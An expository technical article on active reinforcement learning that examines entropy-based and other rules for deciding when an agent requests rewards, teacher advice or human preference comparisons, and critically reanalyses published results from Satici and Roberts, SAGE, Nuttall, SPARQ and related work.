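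Satici and Roberts tested the rule in three simulated tasks and reported that it matched ordinary training with as few as 20% of the rewards. The best results come close to that figure. It is harder to tell how much of the saving comes from entropy, because the most reliable versions of the rule also make the agent ask for rewards at regular intervals.

### The algorithm step by step

The agent has one network for choosing actions and another that serves as the reward model. It also keeps two stores of experience. The replay buffer holds every step the agent has taken, and the feedback buffer holds only the steps whose true reward it has seen. Each step of training runs as follows:

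1. The agent chooses an action, sometimes at random so that it explores.
2. It computes its confidence for the current state and action.
3. It takes the action and sees the next state. If its confidence is 0.25 or lower, it also requests the reward.
4. It saves the step in the replay buffer, and in the feedback buffer too if it received a reward.
5. It draws a random batch of steps from the feedback buffer and updates the reward model on them.
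6. It draws a random batch from the replay buffer, fills in any missing rewards with predictions, and updates the action network.

The predictions come from a second copy of the reward model, which the agent replaces with the latest version at the end of each episode to keep predictions stable within an episode. The printed pseudocode mistakenly clears the reward variable only when an episode starts, so after the first request in an episode, every step without a request would carry the last reward received instead of a blank.

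Policy confidence is 1 minus the policy entropy. In the task with four moves, this entropy is computed from the softmax of the Q-values and has to be divided by its maximum of 2 bits to stay between 0 and 1. The other two tasks have continuous actions, and the policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution over them.

For the reward confidence, Satici and Roberts clip the reward entropy to the range from 0 to 10, divide by 10 and subtract the result from 1. To combine the two confidences, they take the harmonic mean:

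confidence = 2 / (1/C_policy + 1/C_reward)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is, so doubt about either the action or the reward makes a request more likely.

Suppose the agent chooses one of four moves with a probability of about 94%, so its policy confidence is 0.8. Its reward model predicts this step's reward with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so its reward confidence is 0.4. The harmonic mean of the two confidences is 2 / (1.25 + 2.5) = 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the agent doesn't ask for the reward.

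### The terms that force a request

A confident agent can get stuck in a loop where it skips rewards for long stretches and so learns nothing that could lower its confidence. Satici describes this loop in *Improving RL Efficiency via Online Autonomous Curricula based on Agent Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation on the same method. To break the loop, Satici and Roberts multiply the confidence by a term that shrinks with n, the number of steps since the agent last received a reward. They call this regularisation and tried two versions of the term, an exponential e^(−0.5n) and a hyperbolic 1/(1 + n).

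The table shows how confidence falls as the agent skips rewards, for the state above and for a completely certain agent.

| Steps already skipped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.53, exponential | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.20 | – |
| Confidence 0.53, hyperbolic | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 | – |
| Confidence 1, exponential | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Confidence 1, hyperbolic | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

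Either term forces a request after two skipped steps if the agent's confidence stays at 0.53, and after three if it stays at 1. Under the published settings, an agent with regularisation therefore requests a reward at least once every four steps, however confident it is.

At any given confidence, the agent asks at least as often with the hyperbolic term as with the exponential one, because the hyperbolic term is lower after one or two skipped steps and the agent has to ask by the third anyway. Satici and Roberts describe the exponential term as the steeper of the two, but it falls faster only in the long run.

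### Results in the three tasks

Key-lock is a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent gains 500 points for picking up a key and 1,000 for opening a lock, and loses 400 for falling into a pit and 10 for any other move. In Fetch-Push, a robot arm pushes a block to a target, and the reward is −1 at every step until the block is there, when it is 0. In the parking task, the agent steers a car into one of 30 spaces, with a penalty at each step that grows with the car's distance from the right position and direction.

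In each task, the full-feedback baseline is a standard algorithm that receives every reward. Key-lock uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network. Parking uses advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is. Fetch-Push uses hindsight experience replay (HER), which learns from failed attempts by treating the block's final position as if it had been the target. The query rules run on top of the same algorithms.

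The table gives the median best score for each method and, after the slash, the number of rewards the median run needed to learn the task. Higher scores are better, which in the last two columns means scores nearer zero.

| Rule | Key-lock | Fetch-Push | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 996 / 226,000 | −9.7 / 961,000 | −5.53 / 431,000 |
| Random querying | 847 / 280,000 | – | – |
| Constant querying | 900 / 180,000 | – | – |
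| Policy entropy | 659 / 233,000 | under 20% success | −8.88 / 24,000 |
| Policy entropy, exponential | 961 / 197,000 | −8.85 / 450,000 | −5.55 / 174,000 |
| Policy entropy, hyperbolic | 888 / 191,000 | −9.5 / 306,000 | −7.50 / 99,000 |
| Both entropies | 997 / 116,000 | under 20% success | −9.15 / 27,000 |
| Both entropies, exponential | 977 / 165,000 | −9.15 / 411,000 | −6.13 / 150,000 |
| Both entropies, hyperbolic | 967 / 123,000 | −9.0 / 216,000 | −5.51 / 101,000 |

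In key-lock, combining both entropies without regularisation clearly worked best. It matched DQN's score with about half the rewards, and it scored higher than constant querying with 36% fewer rewards. Policy entropy alone had the lowest score and still used more rewards than DQN.

In the other two tasks, both rules failed without regularisation. With the hyperbolic term, the combined rule matched full feedback in parking with 23% of the rewards, and did slightly better than full feedback in Fetch-Push with 22%. Satici and Roberts recommend this version for general use because it was at or near the top in every task. They accept that some of the score differences in Fetch-Push may be due to chance because there were so few runs.

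Comparing how many rewards agents request can be misleading when their scores differ. In parking, the agent using policy entropy requested about 95% fewer rewards, but it did so by settling on a much worse policy.

Satici and Roberts conclude that their approach needed fewer rewards than random querying, constant querying and full feedback in all cases. In key-lock, this held for all three versions that combine policy and reward entropy, but all three versions based on policy entropy alone used more rewards than constant querying.

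### Why the agents without regularisation stopped asking

The size of the rewards probably explains the failures in Fetch-Push and parking. For the reward confidence to fall to 0.25, the reward entropy has to reach 7.5 bits, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 44 points (or about 440 if the entropy is computed with natural logarithms). In key-lock, the model's reward predictions can easily spread that widely, because a step may bring either −10 or 500.

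In Fetch-Push, every reward is either −1 or 0, so the standard deviation of the true rewards can't exceed 0.5. A model that has learned this range has a reward confidence of at least 0.9 everywhere, even in states where it can't predict which reward the agent will get. In parking, once the agent has some skill, an episode's rewards total between about −5 and −9, so they can't vary by anywhere near 44 points either.

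Policy entropy has the same problem. Each movement in these tasks ranges from −1 to 1, so an agent that chose uniformly at random would have 1 bit of entropy per movement, or 3 bits in Fetch-Push and 2 in parking. These correspond to confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, so an agent with no idea what to do would be much too confident to ask. Combining the two scores doesn't help, because their harmonic mean is never lower than the smaller score.

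All this is inferred from the published formulas, and an untrained network can output a far wider distribution than the task allows. That may explain how the agents in parking collected 24,000 and 27,000 rewards before they stopped asking. Satici and Roberts suggest instead that agents may skip queries more readily when rewards are dense, as in parking, but the same two rules also failed in Fetch-Push, where rewards are sparse.

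Policy entropy seems to have failed in key-lock for a different reason, because that agent used 233,000 rewards and was hardly short of them. Satici and Roberts say that it got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, because it had neither the reward model's confidence nor regularisation to correct it. The softmax probably contributed. Once the Q-value of one move is 1.7 points above the other three, the policy confidence exceeds 0.25 and the agent does not ask for the reward. Each move in key-lock incurs a penalty of 10 points, so a difference of 1.7 may be only estimation error. The agent may have kept asking in states where its estimates were still close together and stopped too early in the states that mattered.

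### How much of the saving comes from the schedule

Satici and Roberts report results for random and constant querying only in key-lock. In Fetch-Push and parking, they compare their rules with full feedback. This comparison shows that the agent can do without most of the rewards, but not that entropy is a good way to choose which ones to request.

The recommended version saved 78% of the rewards in Fetch-Push and 77% in parking. An agent that asked on every fourth step, and learned as quickly per step as one with full feedback, would save 75%. The sizes of the rewards suggest that the entropies in these tasks rarely fall low enough to matter. If so, the regularised agent may have done little more than follow that schedule. In Fetch-Push, for example, a policy confidence of 0.7 and a reward confidence of 0.9 combine to 0.79. At that level both terms force a request on every fourth step, as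 constant querying does.

This too is an inference, and some results don't fit it neatly. With the exponential version of the combined rule, the agent used 411,000 rewards in Fetch-Push, 43% of HER's total. If it also requested rewards on only a quarter of its steps, it must have needed about 1.6 million steps to learn the task, compared with 961,000 for HER. Otherwise, the entropies must have triggered many requests beyond the schedule.

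The hyperbolic version of the combined rule used fewer rewards than the exponential version in all three tasks. Yet at the same confidence, an agent using the hyperbolic version requests rewards at least as often, so it cannot have used fewer simply because the rule was harder to trigger. Either that agent learned in fewer steps or the two agents' confidences diverged during training. Satici thinks the forced requests may act as exploration, much as random actions do. If so, that benefit would come from the schedule, and constant querying might share it.

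Results from robotics show that a fixed schedule can save many queries by itself. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a model that interprets images and text supplies the rewards for a robot. Querying it every 5 steps instead of every 10 doubled the number of queries without consistently raising the robot's success rate. The paper's explanation is that the robot is in nearly identical states when queries are frequent. With one type of reward, performance dropped when the interval grew to 16 steps, so the right interval has to be found by testing.

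The fairest comparison, available in key-lock, is between constant querying and the combined rule with the exponential term, because both use the same schedule. The combined rule scored 977 with 165,000 rewards, while constant querying scored 900 with 180,000, so the combined rule used 8% fewer. Because it asked at least as often per step, using fewer rewards means it must also have learned in fewer steps. Policy entropy with the same term also scored higher than constant querying, at 961, but used more rewards, at 197,000.

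The best evidence for entropy itself comes from the combined rule without regularisation, which has no schedule to help it and did much better than either baseline in key-lock. That result depends, though, on a task with large rewards and on settings chosen for that task. Satici tried confidence thresholds of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the one that gave the fastest improvement in key-lock. The same threshold was used for both baselines, which fixed their rate at one request for every four steps. A schedule tuned in the same way might have had requests every sixth or tenth step and used fewer rewards.

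The two baselines also give some idea of how noisy the totals are. Both query at the same average rate, regardless of what the agent knows, but random querying used 280,000 rewards and constant querying 180,000. Even spacing may help, perhaps because it avoids long gaps. If it doesn't, two rules of about equal merit can differ by 100,000 rewards in this task, more than the gap of 64,000 between constant querying and the best entropy rule. Each figure summarises 25 runs, and more runs would be needed to tell these possibilities apart.

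Satici later tested the recommended version on simulated outbreaks of African swine fever, the kind of problem that motivated the method. The agent sent staff to collect samples from pig farms. This agent and an ordinary one that saw every reward both needed about a third fewer staff than hill climbing, which improves a plan by small changes. The difference between the two agents was within the margin of error in most conditions. This comparison did not include random or constant querying either.

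### Confidence that depends on the units

Dividing every reward by 1,000 would leave the best policy unchanged but lower the reward entropy by log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, which is nearly the whole width of the range from 0 to 10. In key-lock, the key would then be worth 0.5, the lock 1, a pit −0.4 and any other move −0.01. The standard deviation of these rewards could never exceed 0.7, so a reward model that had learned their range would have a confidence of at least 0.85 in every state.

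The policy confidence, by contrast, would fall close to zero, because the Q-values of the four moves would typically differ by hundredths of a point. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so the agent would request a reward in almost every state. Changing the units could take the same agent in the same grid from skipping most rewards to skipping almost none. An agent that used reward entropy alone would instead stop asking.

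The dissertation includes a correction that the paper leaves out. Before applying the softmax, Satici divides the Q-values in each state by the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant then does not change the probabilities, and Satici concludes that the confidence no longer depends on the scale of the Q-values.

That is correct for the policy entropy, but the correction creates a new difficulty. Four numbers whose squares add up to 1 cannot be very far apart. The set that most favors one move has one value of 0.87 and three of −0.29, and the softmax gives that move a probability of only 51%. The entropy is then 1.77 bits out of 2, and the policy confidence is 0.12. Even with a reward confidence of 1, the harmonic mean would be 0.21. If applied literally, both entropy rules would request every reward in key-lock and behave exactly like DQN. But policy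 entropy scored 659 and DQN 996, so the experiments must have used some other scaling.

The reward entropy has no comparable correction. Clipping it and dividing by 10 give it the same numerical range as the policy entropy, but the confidence still changes if the same reward is expressed in thousands of points instead of points. A simple remedy, which Satici and Roberts did not test, would be to divide the rewards by their standard deviation over the data collected so far before training the reward model. The threshold would then apply to a prediction's uncertainty relative to the usual variation in rewards.

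### Predicted noise in tasks that have none

Satici describes reward entropy as a measure of the reward model's lack of information. The way the model learns its standard deviation makes that doubtful. For a step with true reward r, predicted mean μ and predicted standard deviation σ, the loss is, apart from a constant,

ln σ + (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first part of the loss penalises an unnecessarily large σ, and the second penalises a small σ when the prediction is wrong. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar steps. The model therefore learns how far its predictions tend to be from the rewards it has already seen. With human feedback, this error includes the aleatoric uncertainty in people's marks.

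All three tasks are deterministic, so there is no noise for σ to measure. A large σ in key-lock means either that the network hasn't yet fitted the rewards it has or that its description of the state treats situations with different rewards as the same. Asking again can help in the first case, which may be why reward entropy was useful in key-lock even though it isn't designed to detect missing data.

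The reward model's σ gives no reliable warning about situations the agent has never seen. Suppose an agent has collected 5,000 rewards of −10 and has not yet found the key. The model can fit these rewards perfectly by predicting −10 with a tiny σ in every state, and nothing in the loss makes it less certain about the square with the key. When the agent first reaches that square, its reward confidence may be 1. Unless the policy entropy or the regularisation happens to trigger a request, the agent misses the reward of 500 and trains on a prediction of −10.

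In a method for learning from human preferences, Singha (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement and aleatoric uncertainty by variation among the people giving feedback. Satici and Roberts have two copies of their reward model, but one is an older version of the other, so the two cannot serve as an ensemble.

### Reward models too confident to ask

Satici and Roberts also varied the size of the networks in key-lock, using the combined rule with the hyperbolic term. A large action network with a small reward model worked best. Agents with large reward models failed to learn the task. Satici and Roberts think that these models overfitted the early rewards and became overconfident, so the agents asked for too few new ones. They conclude that the reward model has to be smaller than the action network for the method to save rewards.

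The training procedure explains this. The agent updates its reward model at every step, whether or not it has received a new reward, so when it asks less, it trains on the same few rewards more often. A large network can memorise them, and once its errors on them vanish, the loss pushes σ towards zero. Any σ below about 0.24 gives a negative entropy, which the clipping turns into full confidence. The agent then has even less reason to ask, so it doesn't receive the rewards that would expose the model's errors.

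Too few requests can't be the only cause, however. With the hyperbolic term, even a fully confident agent asks on every fourth step, and constant querying at that rate reached a score of 900 in key-lock. The predictions used for the other three quarters of the rewards were probably also at fault. If a large model memorised early rewards and guessed badly elsewhere, most of the agent's training data would have been wrong, and one true reward in four would not have been enough to compensate.

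The agent could detect this by holding some of the requested rewards out of training and checking whether the model's errors on them are about as large as its σ predicts. If the errors are much larger, the agent should rely less on σ and ask more often. The held-out rewards should come from randomly chosen steps, because a sample of only the steps where the model was uncertain would leave out its confident mistakes. An agent that chooses all its queries at random gets such a sample automatically, and it keeps collecting new rewards at the same rate however confident its reward model becomes.

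## Asking a teacher when the policy is undecided

Policy entropy measures an agent's uncertainty about what to do. It is an awkward trigger for requesting rewards, because a reward only scores an action the agent has already chosen. A teacher, which may be a person, a trained agent or a large AI model, can address the uncertainty directly by telling the agent what to do. Teaching often helps a great deal, but it is less clear that an agent gains much by asking when it is uncertain rather than getting the same amount of help at random or early on.

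### How advice differs from a reward

Suppose the kitchen robot turns left and receives a mark of 0. It learns what that turn was worth but nothing about the alternatives. If the person recommends an action instead, the robot can take it without trying the others, but it doesn't learn how much better that action is. To give an approval, the person marks the robot's choice as right or wrong compared with the best action available. To give a penalty, the person subtracts points from the task's reward when the choice looks wrong, which changes the quantity the robot is trying to maximise.

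The harm from a teacher's mistakes is easiest to calculate in a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a situation, picks one action, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. Suppose an agent files each article under one of 100 topics. Its reward is 1 for the right topic and 0 for any other, and it asks its teacher, an editor, whenever its policy entropy is above a threshold. The editor is right with probability q.

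If the editor recommends a topic and the agent always follows the advice, each question changes the expected reward by q − p, where q is the editor's chance of being right and p is the agent's. At first the agent spreads its probability over all 100 topics, so p is about 0.01, and even an editor with q = 0.3 raises the expected reward by about 0.29 per question. Later, the agent may be right 60% of the time on the articles that still trigger a question, and the same editor then lowers the expected reward by 0.3 per question. The entropy threshold cannot account for this, because the agent's entropy contains no information about the editor.

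Bad advice also sets a minimum on the agent's regret. Compared with always choosing the right topic, an agent that always obeys loses an average of 1 − q points per question. If it keeps asking about 5% of articles and the editor has q = 0.7, it loses 150 points over 10,000 articles, and the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of articles. If the number of questions grows only with the square root of the number of articles, the agent asks 100 questions and loses 30 points.

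Penalties are less forgiving. Suppose the editor takes off P points when a topic looks wrong, and judges correctly with probability q. In the rounds where the agent asks, the right topic earns 1 − (1 − q)P on average and a wrong one earns −qP, so the difference between them is

1 + (2q − 1)P

With q = 0.8 and P = 1, the difference rises from 1 to 1.6, which makes the right topic easier to learn. With q = 0.3 and P = 1, it falls to 0.6. With q = 0.3 and P = 3, it falls to −0.2, and the agent learns to prefer wrong topics. An editor who is right 30% of the time can therefore help a beginner by recommending topics, but does harm from the start by giving penalties.

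### Several trainers of unknown reliability

An agent can cope better with bad teachers if it estimates how reliable each one is. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives its ordinary rewards throughout, and trainers also mark some of its actions as right or wrong. If a trainer gives the correct verdict with probability C, the agent's policy becomes

π(a|s) ∝ π_R(a|s) · (C/(1 − C))^Δ

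where π_R is the policy it has learned from rewards and Δ is the number of "right" verdicts on the action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The experiments used four simulated trainers with C set to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. One "right" from the first trainer multiplies an action's weight by 9, and one from the last multiplies it by 0.43. The last trainer is wrong more often than right, so an approval from that trainer counts as mild evidence against the action.

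The agent does not know these values in advance, so it estimates them as the verdicts come in. In a small game modelled on Pac-Man, an agent that assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was different. An agent that estimated C did well at every value from 0.2 to 0.8, though an agent given the correct value did best.

The agent chooses its questions by calculating the probability p that an action is the best one in its state. It treats each Q-value as a Gaussian that narrows with the number of visits, works out how likely the action's value is to be the highest, and combines the result with the trainers' verdicts. If the agent scored each action by the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p, it would ask about some actions it had evidence on before those it had none on, because this entropy peaks at p = 0.5. Before the agent has any evidence, each of four actions has p =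 0.25 and scores only 0.81 bits, while an action that has risen to 0.5 scores a full bit. The problem gets worse with more actions, because the starting score falls, reaching 0.47 bits with ten.

One-versus-all entropy corrects this by rescaling the probability before taking the entropy. With N actions,

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

The rescaling divides the probability that some other action is best among the N − 1 other actions, so p = 1/N gives p′ = 0.5 and the maximum score of 1 bit. In the example with four actions, p = 0.25 scores 1 and p = 0.5 scores 0.81, the reverse of the ordinary entropy. With two actions, the two measures are identical.

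The table compares an agent that asks about the highest-scoring actions with one that gets no feedback and one that gets feedback on randomly chosen actions from the same episodes. The first six rows give the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent learns faster. The last three give the percentage of time during training that an agent choosing insulin doses kept a simulated diabetes patient's blood glucose in a healthy range.

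| Task | No feedback | Random choice | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man-like game | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, slightly constrained | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, more constrained | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
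| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. In the Pac-Man-like game, choosing at random achieved about three quarters of the total gain. But choosing by entropy was never worse than choosing at random, and on the most constrained Frozen Lake map it scored 38% higher. This is some of the clearest evidence that choosing questions by uncertainty about actions can help. However, the tasks were small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action, and a pre-trained agent replaced the human experts.

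### Undecided between equally good actions

In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. On the constrained maps, every successful route passes through one or more narrow gates, so a wrong move near a gate matters. Taxi and the open map have many successful routes. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the different results to this difference in routes. Where several actions are acceptable, the agent may be uncertain about all of them even though none is clearly better, and choosing questions at random can be just as useful.

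More experience doesn't necessarily remove harmless indecision like that of the robot that can pass the chair on either side. If two of the four actions are equally good and better than the rest, each has a probability p = 0.5 of being the best, however often the agent has tried them, because their Gaussians narrow around the same value and keep overlapping. Both therefore keep a one-versus-all entropy of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.22 for an action with p = 0.9. The agent keeps asking, although comparing the two actions' returns would show that the choice doesn't matter.

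Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) point out in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* that a familiar state can still be critical if a small change in the agent's estimates would alter its decision. Advice may be unnecessary in an unfamiliar state if every plausible estimate favours the same action.

### A vision-language model as the teacher

*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses policy entropy to decide when a small neural network, the student, should consult a teacher, a large vision-language model that interprets images and text. The method, SAGE, divides the student's policy entropy by its maximum. If the result is above a threshold, the teacher receives the current image and names one action, which the student carries out. The student learns from its own actions by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and from the teacher's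 by imitation. SAGE stores the teacher's answers to avoid repeating queries about identical states. The student acts alone in the final tests.

The threshold was 0.75 in most tasks, which is demanding. A student evenly split between two of four moves has a normalised entropy of 0.5, so it would not ask. In EZPoints, where the student builds a formula from 13 possible symbols, it has to be about evenly split between seven symbols before it asks.

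The table shows the results after 100,000 steps with Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher. Each figure is the peak return averaged over three runs. The highest possible return is 10 in EZPoints and 1 in CardMaze, where the student has to match the suits of five cards in a row. Fetch, GoToDoor and LavaGap are small navigation tasks.

| Task | Student alone | Teacher alone | SAGE | SAGE, random teacher | SAGE, rule-based oracle | Steps with a query |
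|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.697 | 1.7% |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 1.2% |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.663 | 13.3% |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.059 | 0.456 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.115 | 0.268 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.000 | 0.945 | 2.0% |

The advice clearly helped only in CardMaze, where the student solved the task perfectly although neither student nor teacher could do so alone. The gain in GoToDoor is about as large as the variation between runs, and in LavaGap the advice made a capable student worse. The oracle's lower score in CardMaze probably means that one of the three runs failed.

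Bonetta and colleagues attribute the high query rate in CardMaze to its variety of states. But they also set the threshold there at 0.25, rather than the 0.75 used elsewhere, which makes a query much easier to trigger. In a separate sweep on the same task, thresholds between about 0.05 and 0.45 worked well, so 0.75 would have been a poor choice. Normalising the entropy puts different tasks on the same scale but doesn't make one threshold right for all of them.

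Imitation was essential. Without it, the student still carried out the teacher's actions in uncertain states but scored at or near zero in most tasks, even with the rule-based oracle. The PPO update leaves out the teacher's actions, so they train the policy directly only through imitation. Bonetta and colleagues also tried giving more weight to advice that seemed to lead to higher rewards, which should have protected the student from a bad teacher, but this made no consistent difference. The student asks most of its questions early, when it has seen few successes and can't yet tell good advice from bad.

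A teacher's own score is a poor guide to its usefulness. Gemma3-27B scored −3.4 playing EZPoints alone, far below Qwen, yet a student with Gemma as its teacher reached the maximum of 10. On the three navigation tasks, Gemma's students did no better than a student without a teacher, and in LavaGap Gemma's advice reduced the return from 0.945 to zero. A teacher that fails to finish the task can still give useful advice if enough of its individual suggestions are sensible.

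Bonetta and colleagues compared SAGE with DAgger, which asks the teacher at every step. DAgger scored 0.993 in CardMaze with 25,000 queries, while SAGE needed about 13,000 to reach 1.000. But DAgger learns only by imitation and ignores the rewards, so the two methods differ in more than when they query the teacher. The comparison did not include a version of SAGE that asked at random or on a schedule. Since SAGE makes most of its queries early in training, a student that asked for help only at the beginning might have done about as well.

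### Confident and wrong

Bonetta and colleagues warn that a policy can become confident while still performing badly. Their FrozenLake student reached the goal only about one time in ten, yet it asked for help on fewer than 2% of its steps. Asking Qwen more often might not have helped, because Qwen was little better at the task, but the oracle's results show that good advice would have. Copying a teacher can itself cause this failure. Imitating a wrong answer makes the student more certain of it, which lowers the policy's entropy and makes the student less likely to ask in similar states.

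An agent can also be wrongly confident because it has learned the wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. In a version with the coin elsewhere, the agent could ask an expert for an action whenever it was unusually unsure compared with its training, for example when its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training states.

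All five rules of this kind beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent asked most often when it reached the far right wall, where the coin used to be. It became uncertain when its usual plan stopped working, which could be long after it had passed the coin. No measure based only on the agent's action probabilities can detect a mistake the agent makes with full confidence.

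### Uncertainty about values

Another option is to ask when the agent's estimates of future return are uncertain. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022) compares three ways of measuring this uncertainty in an agent that could request up to 2,000 actions from a trained teacher. The first takes the variance of the Q-values across an ensemble of networks. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and measures how much its output varies. The third uses a variance network, which predicts a mean and a variance for each Q-value. With each method, the agent averaged the variance over the available actions and asked for advice if the average exceeded a threshold.

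The table shows the area under the learning curve in four standard control tasks, averaged over 15 runs. Higher is better.

| Task | No advice | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,166 | 1,212 | 1,254 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −13,959 | −12,857 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −11,506 | −10,818 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,858 | 1,992 | 1,967 |

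The variance network was significantly better than the others in Cartpole and Acrobot, and about equal to the ensemble in the other two tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, the variance network had used 409 pieces of advice after 100 episodes, compared with 1,653 for the ensemble and all 2,000 for dropout.

These results partly reflect differences in when the agents asked. With the same threshold in Cartpole, the dropout agent had used its whole query budget by episode 25, while the ensemble agent had made about one query by episode 30. The dropout uncertainty estimate kept rising even after the agent had solved the task. The learners also differed, because the ensemble agent averaged several networks to choose its actions. Nuttall included neither an agent that asked at random nor one that used its budget at the start, so the results don't show how much the uncertainty estimates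 improved the timing of queries.

To avoid tuning a threshold for every task, Nuttall tried a rule that compares the agent's current uncertainty with recent values. At first the agent asks for advice when its uncertainty is higher than in 75% of recent steps. That percentage rises while the agent's returns are improving and falls when they get worse. In Cartpole, the rule reduced the amount of advice requested with dropout by a third. Overall, it performed about as well as fixed thresholds, but in Lunar Lander the variance network's score rose from 1,967 to 3,227 and the ensemble's fell from 1,992 to 934, below the score of the agent with no advice.

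None of the three methods gave well-calibrated uncertainties for Q-values, and most estimates were too low. In Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.11 and the variance network's was 5.66, yet the ensemble had no clear advantage with a fixed threshold. Nuttall suggests that calibration may matter less for requesting advice than for other uses. A threshold tuned to each task can make up for consistently low estimates, provided they are higher where the agent needs help.

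### Asking when progress stalls

An agent can decide when to ask based on its results rather than its confidence. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) designed SPARQ, a rule under which the agent asks when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again. In principle, this can catch a confident mistake, because an agent that keeps failing will ask however low its entropy is. But an agent that has mastered the task also stops improving, so it may keep asking for help it no longer needs. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest turning off questions once the success rate is high enough.

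They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program supplying the correct action when asked.

| Rule | Success rate | Share of query budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ and random querying both matched constant asking with about half the queries, though random querying used slightly fewer than SPARQ and had a slightly higher return. Asking every time had the highest return because the penalty for each query was only 0.05. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random querying. They explain the close final results by the simplicity of the task. The robot sees only the cube's two coordinates and gets a signal that reflects its distance from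 the cube, so help is about equally useful at many moments. They expect progress to be a better guide in harder tasks, which they did not test.

### The same number of questions at different times

Shihab and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the SAGE experiments and from Nuttall's. They compared several query rules over 20 runs, using the same learner and initial training for every rule. Their agent followed instructions in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds, with language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as teachers.

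Asking at every step was worse than never asking, because the teachers' mistakes overrode a policy that was already improving. A rule based on uncertainty alone also did worse than never asking. Its score was above the threshold in almost every state, so it asked almost every time.

Their own rule estimates the value of advice before the agent asks for it, much as the expected-gain method does for questions to a robot's operator. The rule subtracts a margin for error from this estimate, and the agent asks only if the result exceeds the cost of the query. With either teacher, this raised the average return in GoToObj, where the agent has to reach an object, by about 0.03 over never asking. The agent asked 75 to 82 times over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 times when it asked at every step. In a second task, GoToLocal, advice had no measurable benefit, but the agent still asked about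 60 times.

Shihab and colleagues then compared their rule with two simpler ones that made the same number of calls, one at random times and the other early. Their rule beat random timing only in GoToObj with the smaller teacher, and it never did significantly better than asking early. They conclude that the benefit came from making a small number of calls in a task where advice helps, and that they had not shown any advantage from choosing the right states. However, the number of calls in the early schedule came from their more elaborate rule, and would otherwise have had to be found by trial and error.

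## Ensemble disagreement in learning from human comparisons

An agent that learns from human comparisons picks pairs of clips from recordings of its behaviour for a person to judge. An hour of recordings cut into 1.5-second clips gives 2,400 clips and almost 2.9 million possible pairs, but a person who takes four seconds per pair can judge only 900 in an hour.

Ensemble disagreement is the most common criterion for choosing pairs. There is good evidence that it can produce a more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random. Whether the agent then behaves better depends on the task and sometimes on the algorithm that trains it.

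### How a choice between two clips becomes a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't be compared. They trained a reward model on these choices to predict a reward for every step.

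The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of clip A, the probability that the person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

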